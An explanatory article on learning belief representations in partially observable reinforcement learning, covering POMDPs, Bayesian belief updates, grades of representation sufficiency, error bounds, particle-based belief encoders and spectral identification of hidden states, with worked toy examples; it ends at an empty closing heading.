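# Learning belief representations without supervision in partially observable reinforcement learning

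## Partial observability, histories and belief states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number, its reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and a good policy has a high expected return. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay.

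In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the full state of its environment, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The agent therefore needs no memory of earlier states.

In most real problems, the agent can't observe the full state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) gives the example of a doctor who sees symptoms and test results but not the disease itself. Similarly, a robot in an office building may come to a junction that looks like a dozen others. Such agents have to keep some summary of what they have seen and done, and a large body of research examines whether they can learn a good one without ever being told the hidden state.

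### The model

The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

- a set S of hidden states, a set A of actions and a set Ω of possible observations;
- a transition model T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
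- an observation model O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected reward for action a in state s.

A discount factor and a probability distribution over starting states complete the description. The agent never sees s and has only its history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far in the episode.

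Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if the office robot ignored the history and reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices helps a little, because it stops the robot from repeating one mistake in a loop, but the robot needs memory to act really well.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, built a small game called Sphinx that isolates this need. The agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid with boxes in three corners and a sphinx in the fourth. One box, which varies between episodes, holds a reward of +1. The other two are empty, and opening any box ends the episode. The agent can't tell from the outside which box holds the reward. When it steps next to the sphinx, it incurs a penalty of 0.2 and the number of the right box appears for a single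 step. After that, the screen looks the same whichever box holds the reward.

The best policy is to ask once, remember the number and walk to that box, which gives an undiscounted return of 0.8. Guessing without asking gives 0.33 on average. An agent that asks and then forgets averages about 0.13, less than one that never asks, because it loses 0.2 for asking and still has to guess.

### From history to belief

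An agent could in principle base every decision on its whole history. But the history grows with every step, so, as *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) explains, it does not provide a state of fixed dimension. The agent therefore needs a more compact representation.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent generally needs to know more than the single most probable hidden state, because it has to take its own uncertainty into account. In their tiger problem, the agent faces two closed doors, and opening one gives a reward of −100 (a tiger) while opening the other gives +10 (a prize). Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's true side with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and hears the tiger on the left. If it acted only on the most probable state, it would open the right-hand door, with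 an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, whereas listening again gives a reward of only −1. The optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other.

The summary must therefore capture how sure the agent is as well as which state it considers most likely. A belief state does both because it is a probability distribution over all the hidden states given the history, b(s) = Pr(s | h). In Sphinx, the belief assigns probability one third to each box until the agent asks the sphinx, and then probability one to the box the sphinx named. Formally, the hidden state also includes the agent's position and direction, but these are always on the screen and need no inference.

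The agent does not have to reread its history to compute the belief. It can update the old belief b to a new one, b′, after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

This update applies Bayes' rule in three steps. The sum gives the predicted probability of arriving in s′ from all the states where the agent might have been. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) reweights that prediction by how likely the observation o is in s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the total of these products over all s′, makes the probabilities sum to 1.

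Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent begins with a belief of one third in each non-goal cell. It then tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west (at a wall it stays put). The predicted probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell, and normalising the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although it has seen nothing distinctive. An agent can update its belief from not seeing something, provided that it knows what it would have seen in other cells.

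### Why the belief is enough

The belief discards much of the history, so two very different histories can lead to the same distribution. The central theorem of the subject is that this loss of information never reduces the reward the agent can achieve. The result goes back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965). *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) goes through the proof theorem by theorem.

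The argument runs backwards from the end of the episode. On the last step, the expected reward for action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the history enters this sum only through b. One step earlier, the agent has to weigh the immediate reward, which again depends only on b, against what comes later. The probability of each possible next observation follows from b and a. Each such observation produces one definite next belief, by the update rule, and the value of that belief is already settled. So the best action on the second-to-last step depends only on b as well, and the same reasoning carries back to the first step. In the discounted setting with no fixed end, the same idea becomes an equation for the value V of a belief:

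V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

This has the same form as the equation for an ordinary MDP, except that the states are now beliefs, which the agent can compute. The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting optimally. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes it as lossless, meaning that an agent acting on the belief can do as well as one acting on the full history.

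There is something odd about this construction, as Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge. The reward in the new problem is an average over the agent's own beliefs, so the agent appears to collect reward merely for believing that things are going well. The oddity is harmless as long as the agent computes its belief from a correct model, because the probabilities in it are then the true ones. With a wrong model the guarantee lapses, and this matters for everything an agent learns from data. Hauskrecht adds an exception that depends on the form of the problem. In models where observations or actions take effect with a delay, a distribution over the current state is not sufficient. (An order that the agent has sent but that has not yet taken effect, for instance, may appear nowhere in the state.)

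Åström also showed that an agent with partial observations does at most as well as one that sees the full state, and at least as well as one that must act without any observations. In Sphinx, an agent that could see the right box would earn 1, one that has to ask earns 0.8, and one that can learn nothing about the box earns 0.33. Knowing the right box raises the expected prize by about 0.67, so asking would remain worthwhile as long as the penalty for it was smaller than that.

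### When the sphinx lies

In Sphinx, a single answer is enough to make the belief certain. Wang and colleagues also built a variant, Lying Sphinx, in which the sphinx answers at random half the time and each question carries a penalty of only 0.05. If a random answer is equally likely to name any of the three boxes, and successive answers are independent, then each answer names the right box with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and each wrong box with probability 1/6.

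The boxes stay where they are during an episode, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. If the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each box and the sphinx names box 1, reweighting gives 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 for box 1 and 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 for each of the others. Dividing by their total, 1/3, gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A second answer would update these probabilities in the same way.

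| Answers so far | Belief in box 1 | Belief in box 2 | Belief in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| box 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| box 1, then box 1 | 8/9 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| box 1, then box 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

Each answer multiplies the odds of the named box against any other box by four. The order of the answers does not matter, so an agent can recover the exact belief by counting how often the sphinx has named each box.

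The agent can also use its beliefs to decide when to stop asking. If it asks once and trusts the answer, its return is 2/3 − 0.05, or about 0.62. If it always asks twice, the answers agree half the time, and it then picks correctly with probability 8/9. When they differ, that probability is 4/9. The average is still 2/3, so the second question only lowers the return, to about 0.57. If the agent asks a third time whenever the first two answers differ, its chance of opening the right box rises to 7/9. It then asks two and a half questions on average, for a return of about 0.65. The second answer helps only because the agent can stop at a belief of 8/9 and ask again at a belief of 4/9. An agent that remembered only the latest answer, or only the most likely box, could not follow this policy.

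### What exact updating requires

To apply the update rule, the agent needs T and O. The designer of Lying Sphinx could write them down in a few lines, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without them. It does not know that the sphinx's number refers to a box, that boxes keep their contents, or how often the sphinx lies. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model and leave acquiring one to other work.

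The other obstacle is the size of the belief. It has one entry per hidden state, and in the general case each update considers every pair of old and new states, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. Ten objects that can each be in any of a hundred places already give 10²⁰ hidden states. When the state is continuous, the sum in the update becomes an integral, and the belief may have no finite description. A common remedy is to restrict beliefs to a family of distributions with a few parameters, such as bell curves. This makes updates quick to compute but can badly misdescribe the agent's uncertainty. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and a single bell curve would centre its belief somewhere in between.

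Computing the belief is still much easier than computing the best policy over beliefs. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact planning algorithm became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations, though they had found a very good solution to an 89-state hallway problem with approximate methods. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Hauskrecht cites proofs that finding an optimal policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means nobody expects a fast general algorithm for it, and that the discounted problem with no fixed end is undecidable.

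### Memory in neural networks

Without a model, researchers usually give the agent a neural network with memory and rely on training to make that memory serve as a belief state. A recurrent network keeps a vector of fixed length and at each step computes a new one from the old vector, the last action and the latest observation, so it has the same outward form as the belief update. Two popular designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add learned gates that control how much of the old vector survives each step, which helps the network retain a fact like "box 2" while the agent crosses the grid. A transformer instead keeps encodings of past observations and actions in a window, and at every step combines them using weights assigned by a mechanism called attention. It can access the sphinx's answer from forty steps ago as easily as the latest frame, but the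 amount of computation grows with the window, and anything that has dropped out of the window is lost. Either kind of network can represent a belief, at least approximately, but whether it does depends on the training objective.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Wang and colleagues say that they learn beliefs through unsupervised learning, but their algorithm, Believer, trains on recorded episodes labelled with the true hidden states. "Unsupervised" presumably refers to the type of model rather than the training signal. Believer uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate samples from a distribution, and machine-learning researchers tend to call such models unsupervised whatever data they are trained on.

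Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, use the word more strictly. They trained a GRU to predict future observations, using only observations and actions. Afterwards, they used the true states to train a separate predictor, or probe, to infer the agent's position and orientation from the finished representation. They let no gradient (the signal that adjusts a network's weights) flow from the probe back into the representation, so they could test what it contained without the labels changing it.

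From here on, "unsupervised" means trained without hidden-state labels. Training may still use rewards, observations and the agent's own actions. This definition makes Believer a supervised method. A representation learned from reward alone counts as unsupervised, even though many researchers would not call reinforcement learning unsupervised.

Hidden-state labels are privileged information, which is available during training but not when the agent is deployed. They usually come from a simulator, which must track the full state to run. In Sphinx, the state given to Believer in training is an 8-by-8-by-3 array that differs from the agent's observation only in that the correct box has its own code.

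## What a belief representation has to preserve

Any summary of a history discards information, so whether it is sufficient depends on what the agent needs it for. An agent in Sphinx can pick a box without remembering its route across the grid, but it has to remember far more to predict everything on the next screen. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) defines three grades of sufficiency precisely enough to prove how they are related.

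### Three grades of sufficiency

Let φ be an encoder, a function that turns a history h into a representation z = φ(h). After action a and a new observation o′, the history becomes h′ = (h, a, o′) and the representation becomes z′ = φ(h′). The definitions use five conditions, which must hold for all histories and actions:

- **Reward prediction:** E[r | h, a] = R(φ(h), a). The representation gives the same expected reward as the whole history.
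- **Observation prediction:** P(o′ | h, a) = Pₒ(o′ | φ(h), a). It gives the same probabilities for the next observation.
- **Recurrence:** φ(h′) = ψ(φ(h), a, o′). The agent can compute the new representation from the old one, the action and the new observation, without rereading the history.
- **Self-prediction:** P(z′ | h, a) = P_z(z′ | φ(h), a). The representation predicts its own next value as well as the whole history does.
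- **Value preservation:** if φ(h₁) = φ(h₂), then Q\*(h₁, a) = Q\*(h₂, a) for every action a. Here Q\*(h, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on.

R, Pₒ, ψ and P_z are functions that must exist, though the agent need not know them.

| Grade | Conditions | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | reward prediction, observation prediction, recurrence | predicting rewards and observations |
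| Self-predictive | reward prediction, self-prediction | predicting rewards and the next representation |
| Value-preserving | value preservation | computing optimal values, and so choosing optimal actions |

A self-predictive representation is what Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call an information state. The belief state meets the conditions for the observation-predictive grade. However, an observation-predictive representation need not contain the full belief, because it can merge hidden states that no future observation or reward would tell apart. (Predictive state representations, which consist of predictions about future observations, build on the same idea.)

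### A lamp and a slow box

Two additions to Sphinx show how the grades differ. The first is a lamp on the wall that is red or green, keeps its colour nine steps out of ten, and affects nothing else. The second is that the prize box comes in two kinds. The prompt kind gives a reward of 1 when the agent opens it. The slow kind gives nothing when opened and a reward of 1/γ one step later, which is also worth 1 after discounting. The episode ends when the prize arrives, and the sphinx names both the right box and its kind.

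A representation that keeps the agent's position, the right box, its kind and the lamp's colour is observation-predictive. A representation that drops only the colour can't predict the next screen, because a red lamp will probably stay red. It is still self-predictive, because it predicts the reward and its own next value, neither of which involves the lamp. Subramanian and colleagues make the same point with an environment whose state has two independent components, only one of which affects the reward.

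If the representation also drops the kind of box, the agent loses nothing, since both kinds are worth the same and call for the same actions. The representation therefore still preserves values. But it no longer predicts the reward for opening the right box, which is 1 for one kind and 0 for the other. It also can't predict the next representation, because the episode ends in one case and continues in the other.

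In the opposite direction, each grade guarantees the next. With recurrence, z′ depends only on z, a and o′, so a representation that gives the right probabilities for o′ also gives them for z′. The step from self-prediction to optimal values uses the same backward argument as for beliefs, with z in place of b.

The argument fails without recurrence, though this condition is easy to overlook. An encoder that reprocesses the whole history at every step could leave out the sphinx's answer while the agent is walking and put it back when the agent reaches a box. It would predict every next screen and every reward correctly, but during the walk the agent would lack the information to choose which way to go. Ni and colleagues point out that a recurrent network satisfies the recurrence condition by construction and a transformer does not. They also note that in a POMDP, predicting the next observation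 does not guarantee predicting later ones.

An encoder that outputs the same constant for every history predicts its own next output perfectly, so self-prediction is only useful alongside another condition, such as reward prediction. Value preservation also works as the second condition, because if z determines both the optimal values and the probabilities of z′, it also determines the expected reward, which is the value of the action minus the discounted expected value of z′.

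Coarser grades let an encoder discard more, but that does not make them easier to learn. Ni and colleagues trained agents for each grade with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, adding an auxiliary loss for observation prediction, one for self-prediction, or none. On 20 MiniGrid tasks, small grid worlds with a limited view and a reward only for success, both losses improved on reward alone, and observation prediction helped more. They then took simulated robots with fully visible states and added between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers to what the agent saw. As the noise grew, observation prediction deteriorated much faster than self-prediction. Reward alone did worse than observation prediction, even though it does not train the agent to predict the noise.

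The random numbers were independent from step to step, so the best prediction of them never changed, and even an observation-predictive representation did not have to store them. The damage must therefore have come from the training process, not from a need for more memory.

### What small errors cost

A learned representation will meet these conditions only approximately, but Subramanian and colleagues prove that small errors lead to a bounded loss in return. A representation z and its model form an approximate information state if, at each step t and for every history and action, the model predicts an expected reward within εₜ of the true value and a distribution over z′ within a distance δₜ of the true distribution.

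The agent computes the best policy for this model as if the model were exact. For an episode of T steps, without discounting, set α to zero after the last step and work backwards:

αₜ = εₜ + ρ(V̂ₜ₊₁) δₜ + αₜ₊₁

V̂ is the value function the agent computes from its model, and ρ(V̂) measures how much an error in the predicted distribution can change the predicted value. From step t on, the policy loses at most 2αₜ compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. The factor of 2 appears because the model's value estimate can be αₜ too low for the optimal policy and αₜ too high for the chosen one.

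Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the version for discounted rewards with no fixed end:

J\* − J ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ε + γ δ ρ(V̂)]

J\* is the best expected return any policy could achieve from the whole history, and J is the return of the agent's policy. ε and δ are averages of εₜ and δₜ over time, weighted toward early steps.

The form of ρ depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ(V̂) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V̂. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, values lie between 0 and 10, so ρ(V̂) is at most 5 and the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2. The δ term contributes 1.8 of this. With γ = 0.99 and the same errors, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because the largest possible return is 100.

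The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its model, that ρ(V̂) is finite, and that the error limits hold for every history and action. The last assumption is the most demanding. Training a neural network minimises its average error over the histories it has seen, and this average can be small even when the worst error is large. For example, suppose that an agent in the original Sphinx forgets the answer and then walks for forty steps. Its model correctly predicts a reward of 0 at every step of the walk, then predicts 1/3 for opening a box that pays 1. The average error is below 0.02, but the agent loses the game because of the single error of 0.67.

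Sinha and Mahajan also show what can go wrong when a representation is not an information state. An MDP always has an optimal fixed rule from states to actions, but a fixed rule based on such a representation can be far from optimal. Their example is an endless row of cells with only two different appearances. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action depends on the cell, not just on its appearance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule from appearance to action gets a return of about 4.0, while an agent that changes its rule over time gets the maximum of 10. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the values of actions from experience, can still converge with such a representation, but its final estimates depend on how the agent behaved while it gathered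 the data.

### A point estimate is not a belief

A belief representation has to distinguish between beliefs that call for different actions, and a prediction of the hidden state can fail to do this. Suppose a target is at −1 or +1 with equal probability. Its mean position is 0, the same as for a target that is certainly at 0. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the mean, so it gives the same prediction in both cases. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for going exactly to the target and 0 otherwise, it should go to 0 when the target is certainly there. When the target is at −1 or +1, going to 0 always fails and picking a side succeeds half the time. The difference matters even more if the agent can look before it moves, because looking is valuable only when the target's position is uncertain.

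With a different reward, the mean might be enough. If the agent instead pays the squared distance between its position a and the target's position x, the expected cost is

E[(x − a)²] = (E[x] − a)² + Var(x)

The variance doesn't depend on a, so going to the mean is optimal even though the target is never there. This is the simplest case of a classic result. Subramanian and colleagues list the mean of the hidden state as an information state for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In other settings, the mean and variance together are not always enough.

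### Reconstructing a belief and acting on it

When a point estimate discards too much, one remedy is to preserve the whole belief as faithfully as possible. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, representing beliefs as particles, which are weighted guesses about the hidden state. A particle filter moves the guesses according to a known transition model and reweights them after each observation. A policy network needs a fixed-length vector that does not depend on the order of the particles, so an encoder has to convert the particles into one.

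Gupta and colleagues compared nine encoders on eight tasks, keeping the particle source, policy architecture and learning algorithm (PPO, a standard method) fixed within each task. Some encoders computed statistics, such as the mean and covariance or higher moments. Four used the cumulant-generating function, a transform of the distribution that captures more of its shape. Three were neural networks for sets: Deep Sets and PointNet, which process each particle separately and then pool the results, and the Set Transformer, which uses attention to compare particles. Another baseline gave the policy a stack of recent raw observations instead of a belief. They trained each condition five times and tested each run over 300 episodes.

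One task, Hideout Ant Tag, shows the limits of the mean and covariance. A simulated four-legged robot hunts a target that hides in one of two dens on opposite sides of the arena. The dens come in two mirror-image arrangements, and entering a den from the wrong arrangement ends the episode in failure. Both arrangements produce beliefs with the same mean and covariance. The encoder limited to these two statistics succeeded in 29% of episodes, while the others reached 70–75%. Those scores are close to the 74% probability that the target is in the nearer den, so the better agents may have learned only to go there, which still requires telling the arrangements apart.

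Gupta and colleagues also compared ways of training the encoders. In end-to-end training, the encoder learned from reward together with the policy. In reconstruction pretraining, it first learned to compress the particles so that a decoder could rebuild them. In task-specific pretraining, it first learned to predict something directly relevant to the task, such as the target's position. In both pretraining columns, the encoder was frozen before reinforcement learning began. The choice of training method can matter a lot, as the Set Transformer results show.

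| Task | End-to-end | Reconstruction | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Sweep | 21% | 87% | 100% |
| Faint Beacon | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Diffuse Beacon | 11% | 13% | 91% |
| Odd–Even | 22% | 62% | 87% |
| Ant Tag | 87% | 79% | 87% |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 43% | 40% | 36% |

In the beacon tasks, an agent searches for five survivors with radio beacons, and 100 particles represent where the signals come from in the long run. The particles stand in for a belief but are not a true posterior. In Beacon Sweep, the agent must reach all five survivors, and its score is the share it reaches. Reconstruction helped greatly on this task. In Faint Beacon, the agent may rescue only the survivor whose cluster has the fewest particles, and in Diffuse Beacon, only the one whose cluster is most spread out. Reconstruction barely improved results on either task, where reaching a survivor chosen at random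 would succeed 20% of the time.

A likely reason is that the reconstruction loss measures how much particle mass must move, and how far, to turn the decoder's output into the original. In Faint Beacon, the smallest cluster can have just five fewer particles than the next. Moving three particles between them would reverse their order, which would increase the reconstruction loss only slightly but completely change the right action. Even if the code preserves the cluster sizes, the policy still has to learn to compare them from reward alone. Gupta and colleagues also tried making distances between codes match distances between beliefs, but this gave no consistent benefit.

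The Odd–Even task shows that an agent can have all the available information and still not learn to use it well. The agent must name a hidden integer from 1 to 50 using noisy observations that always share its parity. The baseline without a belief received every observation in the episode but was right only 26% of the time. After learning to output the exact posterior over the 50 integers, all three set networks reached 87%. The complete history satisfies every grade of sufficiency, but the grades only guarantee that a good policy exists for a given representation, not that a learning algorithm will find it.

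These results are consistent with the theory. Subramanian and colleagues show that if the absolute errors in a belief sum to at most ε for every history, the loss in return is at most 2εr/(1 − γ) + 6γεr/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the bound is about 59,600ε. Since the loss cannot exceed 200, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0034, and a reconstruction that looks excellent can have a much larger error than that.

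### Choosing a training target

The strong results with task-specific pretraining are of limited use to an agent that learns without labels. In the beacon tasks, the pretraining label was the position of the correct cluster, which the designers already knew mattered. Gupta and colleagues call such labels privileged and leave finding a substitute to future work. An unsupervised agent has rewards, which reflect what matters but often arrive too rarely to train an encoder well. With reward alone, no encoder exceeded 30% on Faint Beacon or Diffuse Beacon.

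Pretraining on a badly chosen label can also reduce performance. In Lantern Ant Tag, the robot has to search for a target it rarely sees, and the label was the target's position. Deep Sets fell from 59% with end-to-end training to 30% after this pretraining, or 26% when its weights could still adapt. Gupta and colleagues attribute such losses to replacing an uncertain belief with a point estimate. That fits the argument about means, but it may not be the whole explanation, because reconstruction, which keeps the uncertainty, also reduced Deep Sets to 38%. The Set Transformer also showed no clear harm from the position label when its weights could adapt. Each pretrained encoder came from a single pretraining run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

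It is therefore safer for an agent to learn a distribution than a single guess, and to use reward or value to identify which parts of the distribution need to be accurate. The agent can predict a distribution over future observations without labels, but whether these predictions capture the relevant part of the hidden state depends on the environment.

### Testing a representation

Researchers can test a finished representation in several ways, and a good score on one need not mean a good score on another.

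A probe, like the one Guo and colleagues used, tests whether a separate network can recover the hidden state from the representation. Its score depends on how powerful that network is and on how well the exact belief would predict the state. In Lying Sphinx, even the exact belief identifies the right box only two-thirds of the time after one answer, so a probe with 67% accuracy at that point may be doing as well as possible. Accuracy also ignores confidence, which the agent needs to decide whether to ask again. A probe that outputs probabilities, with a score that penalises misplaced confidence, is more informative, but it still can't show whether the policy uses the information the probe recovers.

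Mutual information with the true belief measures, in bits, how much the representation reveals about the whole distribution, without depending on a particular probe. Computing it requires the exact belief, which in turn requires a known model and a manageable number of hidden states, and estimates become unreliable when the vectors are long. It also gives every bit equal weight. Suppose Sphinx also contained eight hidden fair coins, and the agent had seen them all and heard the sphinx's answer. The belief would then carry 8 bits about the coins and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about the box. A representation that kept only the coins would preserve 83% of the information, but the agent would still have to guess the box.

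Return measures the agent's objective and can be computed without access to hidden states. But it depends on both the quality of the representation and the difficulty of learning from it. The Set Transformer scored 21% on Beacon Sweep, but the same network reached 95% when it started from reconstruction and continued to learn, so the lower score doesn't show that it can't represent the beacons. A poor representation can also earn a high return if the task is easy. On Car–Flag, where the agent only has to find out which end of a track holds the reward, the mean and covariance were enough to reach 80%.

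Another check is the representation's rank, the number of independent directions in which it varies across histories. Ni and colleagues used it to detect encoders that had collapsed towards a constant. Measuring rank requires no labels, but a representation full of noise would also have a high rank.

Probes and mutual information require access to the hidden state or the true belief. In a simulator, researchers can supply these for testing even if the agent never sees them in training. Without a simulator, they have to rely on return, rank, and errors in predicting rewards and observations. None of these measures directly shows whether the agent's beliefs are correct.

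## What observations can reveal about hidden states, and at what cost

An agent could predict every observation correctly and still be wrong about the hidden states, because different sets of states can produce exactly the same observations. In such cases, the agent can't identify the true states however much data it collects. Even when the observations are enough to identify them, learning them may take an impractical number of episodes or amount of computing time.

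Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. First describing the environment without referring to hidden states helps show how far a POMDP is identifiable.

### Predictions instead of states

An agent that has never seen a hidden state can still summarise its history by what it expects to observe. A predictive state representation (PSR) does this with a list of probabilities, one for each test. A test is a sequence of future actions and the observations that might follow, and the PSR gives the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

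Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, use a small environment that makes a good example. It has three hidden states in a row, which I will label left, middle and far, and the agent has three actions:

- **Reset** moves the environment to the left state. It shows 1 if the environment was already there and 0 otherwise.
- **Sense** shows the same thing as reset but moves nothing.
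- **Float** always shows 0 and moves the environment at random. From left, it leads to left, middle and far with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. From middle the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and from far they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

The agent knows none of this, but it can reset, float a few times and then sense, and repeat this until it has good estimates of how often it sees a 1. It can then arrange the results in a table, with its past in the rows and tests of the future in the columns.

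| Since the reset | sense shows 1 | float, then sense shows 1 | float twice, then sense shows 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| one float | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.314 |
| two floats | 0.41 | 0.314 | 0.316 |

This is one corner of a Hankel matrix. The full matrix has a row for every history and a column for every test, and each entry is the probability of the observations in that history and test, given the actions in them. The agent can estimate an entry from one long record by counting how often the whole sequence of actions and observations occurs and dividing by how often the actions occur. The estimate is correct only if the agent's choices don't depend on what it has observed, so Shaw and colleagues have the agent explore at random.

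No row of the table is a weighted sum of the other two, so the matrix has a rank of at least three. A fourth row, for three floats, would not raise the rank, because it equals the third row plus 0.16 times the second minus 0.16 times the first. The rank can't exceed the number of hidden states, because a history affects the future only through the belief, so every row is a mixture of the rows that the individual states would produce. The agent has therefore learned that there are at least three hidden states.

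The three predictions can also replace the belief. Call their current values x, y and z. After a float, the new x is the old y, the new y is the old z, and the new z is z + 0.16y − 0.16x. If the agent senses and sees a 1, the predictions become 1, 0.4 and 0.41, as after a reset. If it sees a 0, they become

x′ = 0, y′ = (y − 0.4x)/(1 − x), z′ = (z − 0.41x)/(1 − x)

These formulas hold because sensing doesn't change the hidden state, so the prediction before sensing must equal the average of the two possible predictions after it. After a reset, one float and an observation of 0, the agent predicts that floating once more and then sensing will give a 1 with probability 0.417. The exact belief gives the same probability.

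### From the Hankel matrix to a model

The general method replaces these hand-picked tests with linear algebra. Let F be the matrix that holds, for each history, the joint probability of its observations and each current hidden state. Let B hold the probability of each test from each hidden state. The Hankel matrix H is their product:

H = F B

The agent can estimate H but doesn't know F or B. It can split H into factors of its own, A and V, with a singular value decomposition, a standard technique that also shows the rank. If F and B both have rank equal to the number of hidden states, the two ways of splitting H must be related by some invertible matrix P:

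A = F P⁻¹ and V = P B

Next, the agent needs an update matrix for each pair of action a and observation o. It takes the rows of H for histories that end in that pair, compares them with the rows for the same histories without the ending, and solves for the matrix Mₐₒ that leads from one to the other. The result is

Mₐₒ = P Oₐₒ Tₐ P⁻¹

Tₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. Oₐₒ is a diagonal matrix containing the probability of o in each state when the agent takes a. (Here the observation depends on the state in which the agent acts, not the one it reaches.)

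To predict a sequence of observations, the agent multiplies a starting vector by the update matrices in order, and then by a final vector that adds everything up. In this product, every P⁻¹ is next to a P and cancels with it. The predictions are therefore the same for any invertible P, so observations can't determine P directly. The agent has the right model, but in unknown coordinates. The values x, y and z in the example are one choice of coordinates, and the belief is another.

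### Finding the hidden states again

However, the agent also knows that the right P gives coordinates in which every Oₐₒ is diagonal and every probability lies between 0 and 1. Shaw and colleagues use the diagonal structure to look for P.

Adding up Mₐₒ over all observations gives Mₐ = P Tₐ P⁻¹. If Tₐ is invertible, the agent can cancel the transitions:

Mₐₒ Mₐ⁻¹ = P Oₐₒ P⁻¹

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the diagonal entries of Oₐₒ, the probabilities of seeing o in each hidden state. Its eigenvectors are the columns of P up to scale, which the final vector fixes. If two states have the same probability of showing o, their eigenvalues are equal and the eigenvectors become ambiguous. To avoid accidental ties, Shaw and colleagues take a randomly weighted sum of the matrices for all usable actions and observations. Two states then share an eigenvalue only if they have the same observation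 probabilities under all of those actions.

The method depends on several conditions:

- Random exploration must keep reaching every hidden state.
- F and B must have rank equal to the number of hidden states. For B, this rules out states that no test could distinguish, such as two positions of a switch that isn't connected to anything.
- Some actions must have an invertible, or full-rank, transition matrix. Only the observations under these actions help to separate the states.

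A full-rank action never turns two different beliefs into the same one. Sense qualifies and reset doesn't. Many robot actions qualify because they sometimes fail. If an action leads to a definite next state with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, its matrix has full rank for every p below 1 except possibly 1/2. (An action that swaps two states and works exactly half the time leaves even odds wherever it started.)

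Earlier methods required every action's transition matrix to have full rank and every state to have its own observation probabilities under each action. These requirements exclude even the tiger problem, because opening a door starts a new round with the tiger placed at random. The method of Shaw and colleagues handles this problem because listening leaves the tiger where it is and is more likely to indicate the correct side than the wrong one. The agent then recovers the whole POMDP, except for the names of the states.

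The middle and far states of the float environment are harder to distinguish because they are aliased, with both showing 0 under every action. The rank is still three rather than two, because a float from middle returns to the left state half the time and a float from far never does. But the eigenvectors can't separate the two states, and Shaw and colleagues prove only that the agent recovers the right total probability for each group of aliased states. The values it gives individual states within a group may not be valid probabilities.

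### Two environments that no experiment can separate

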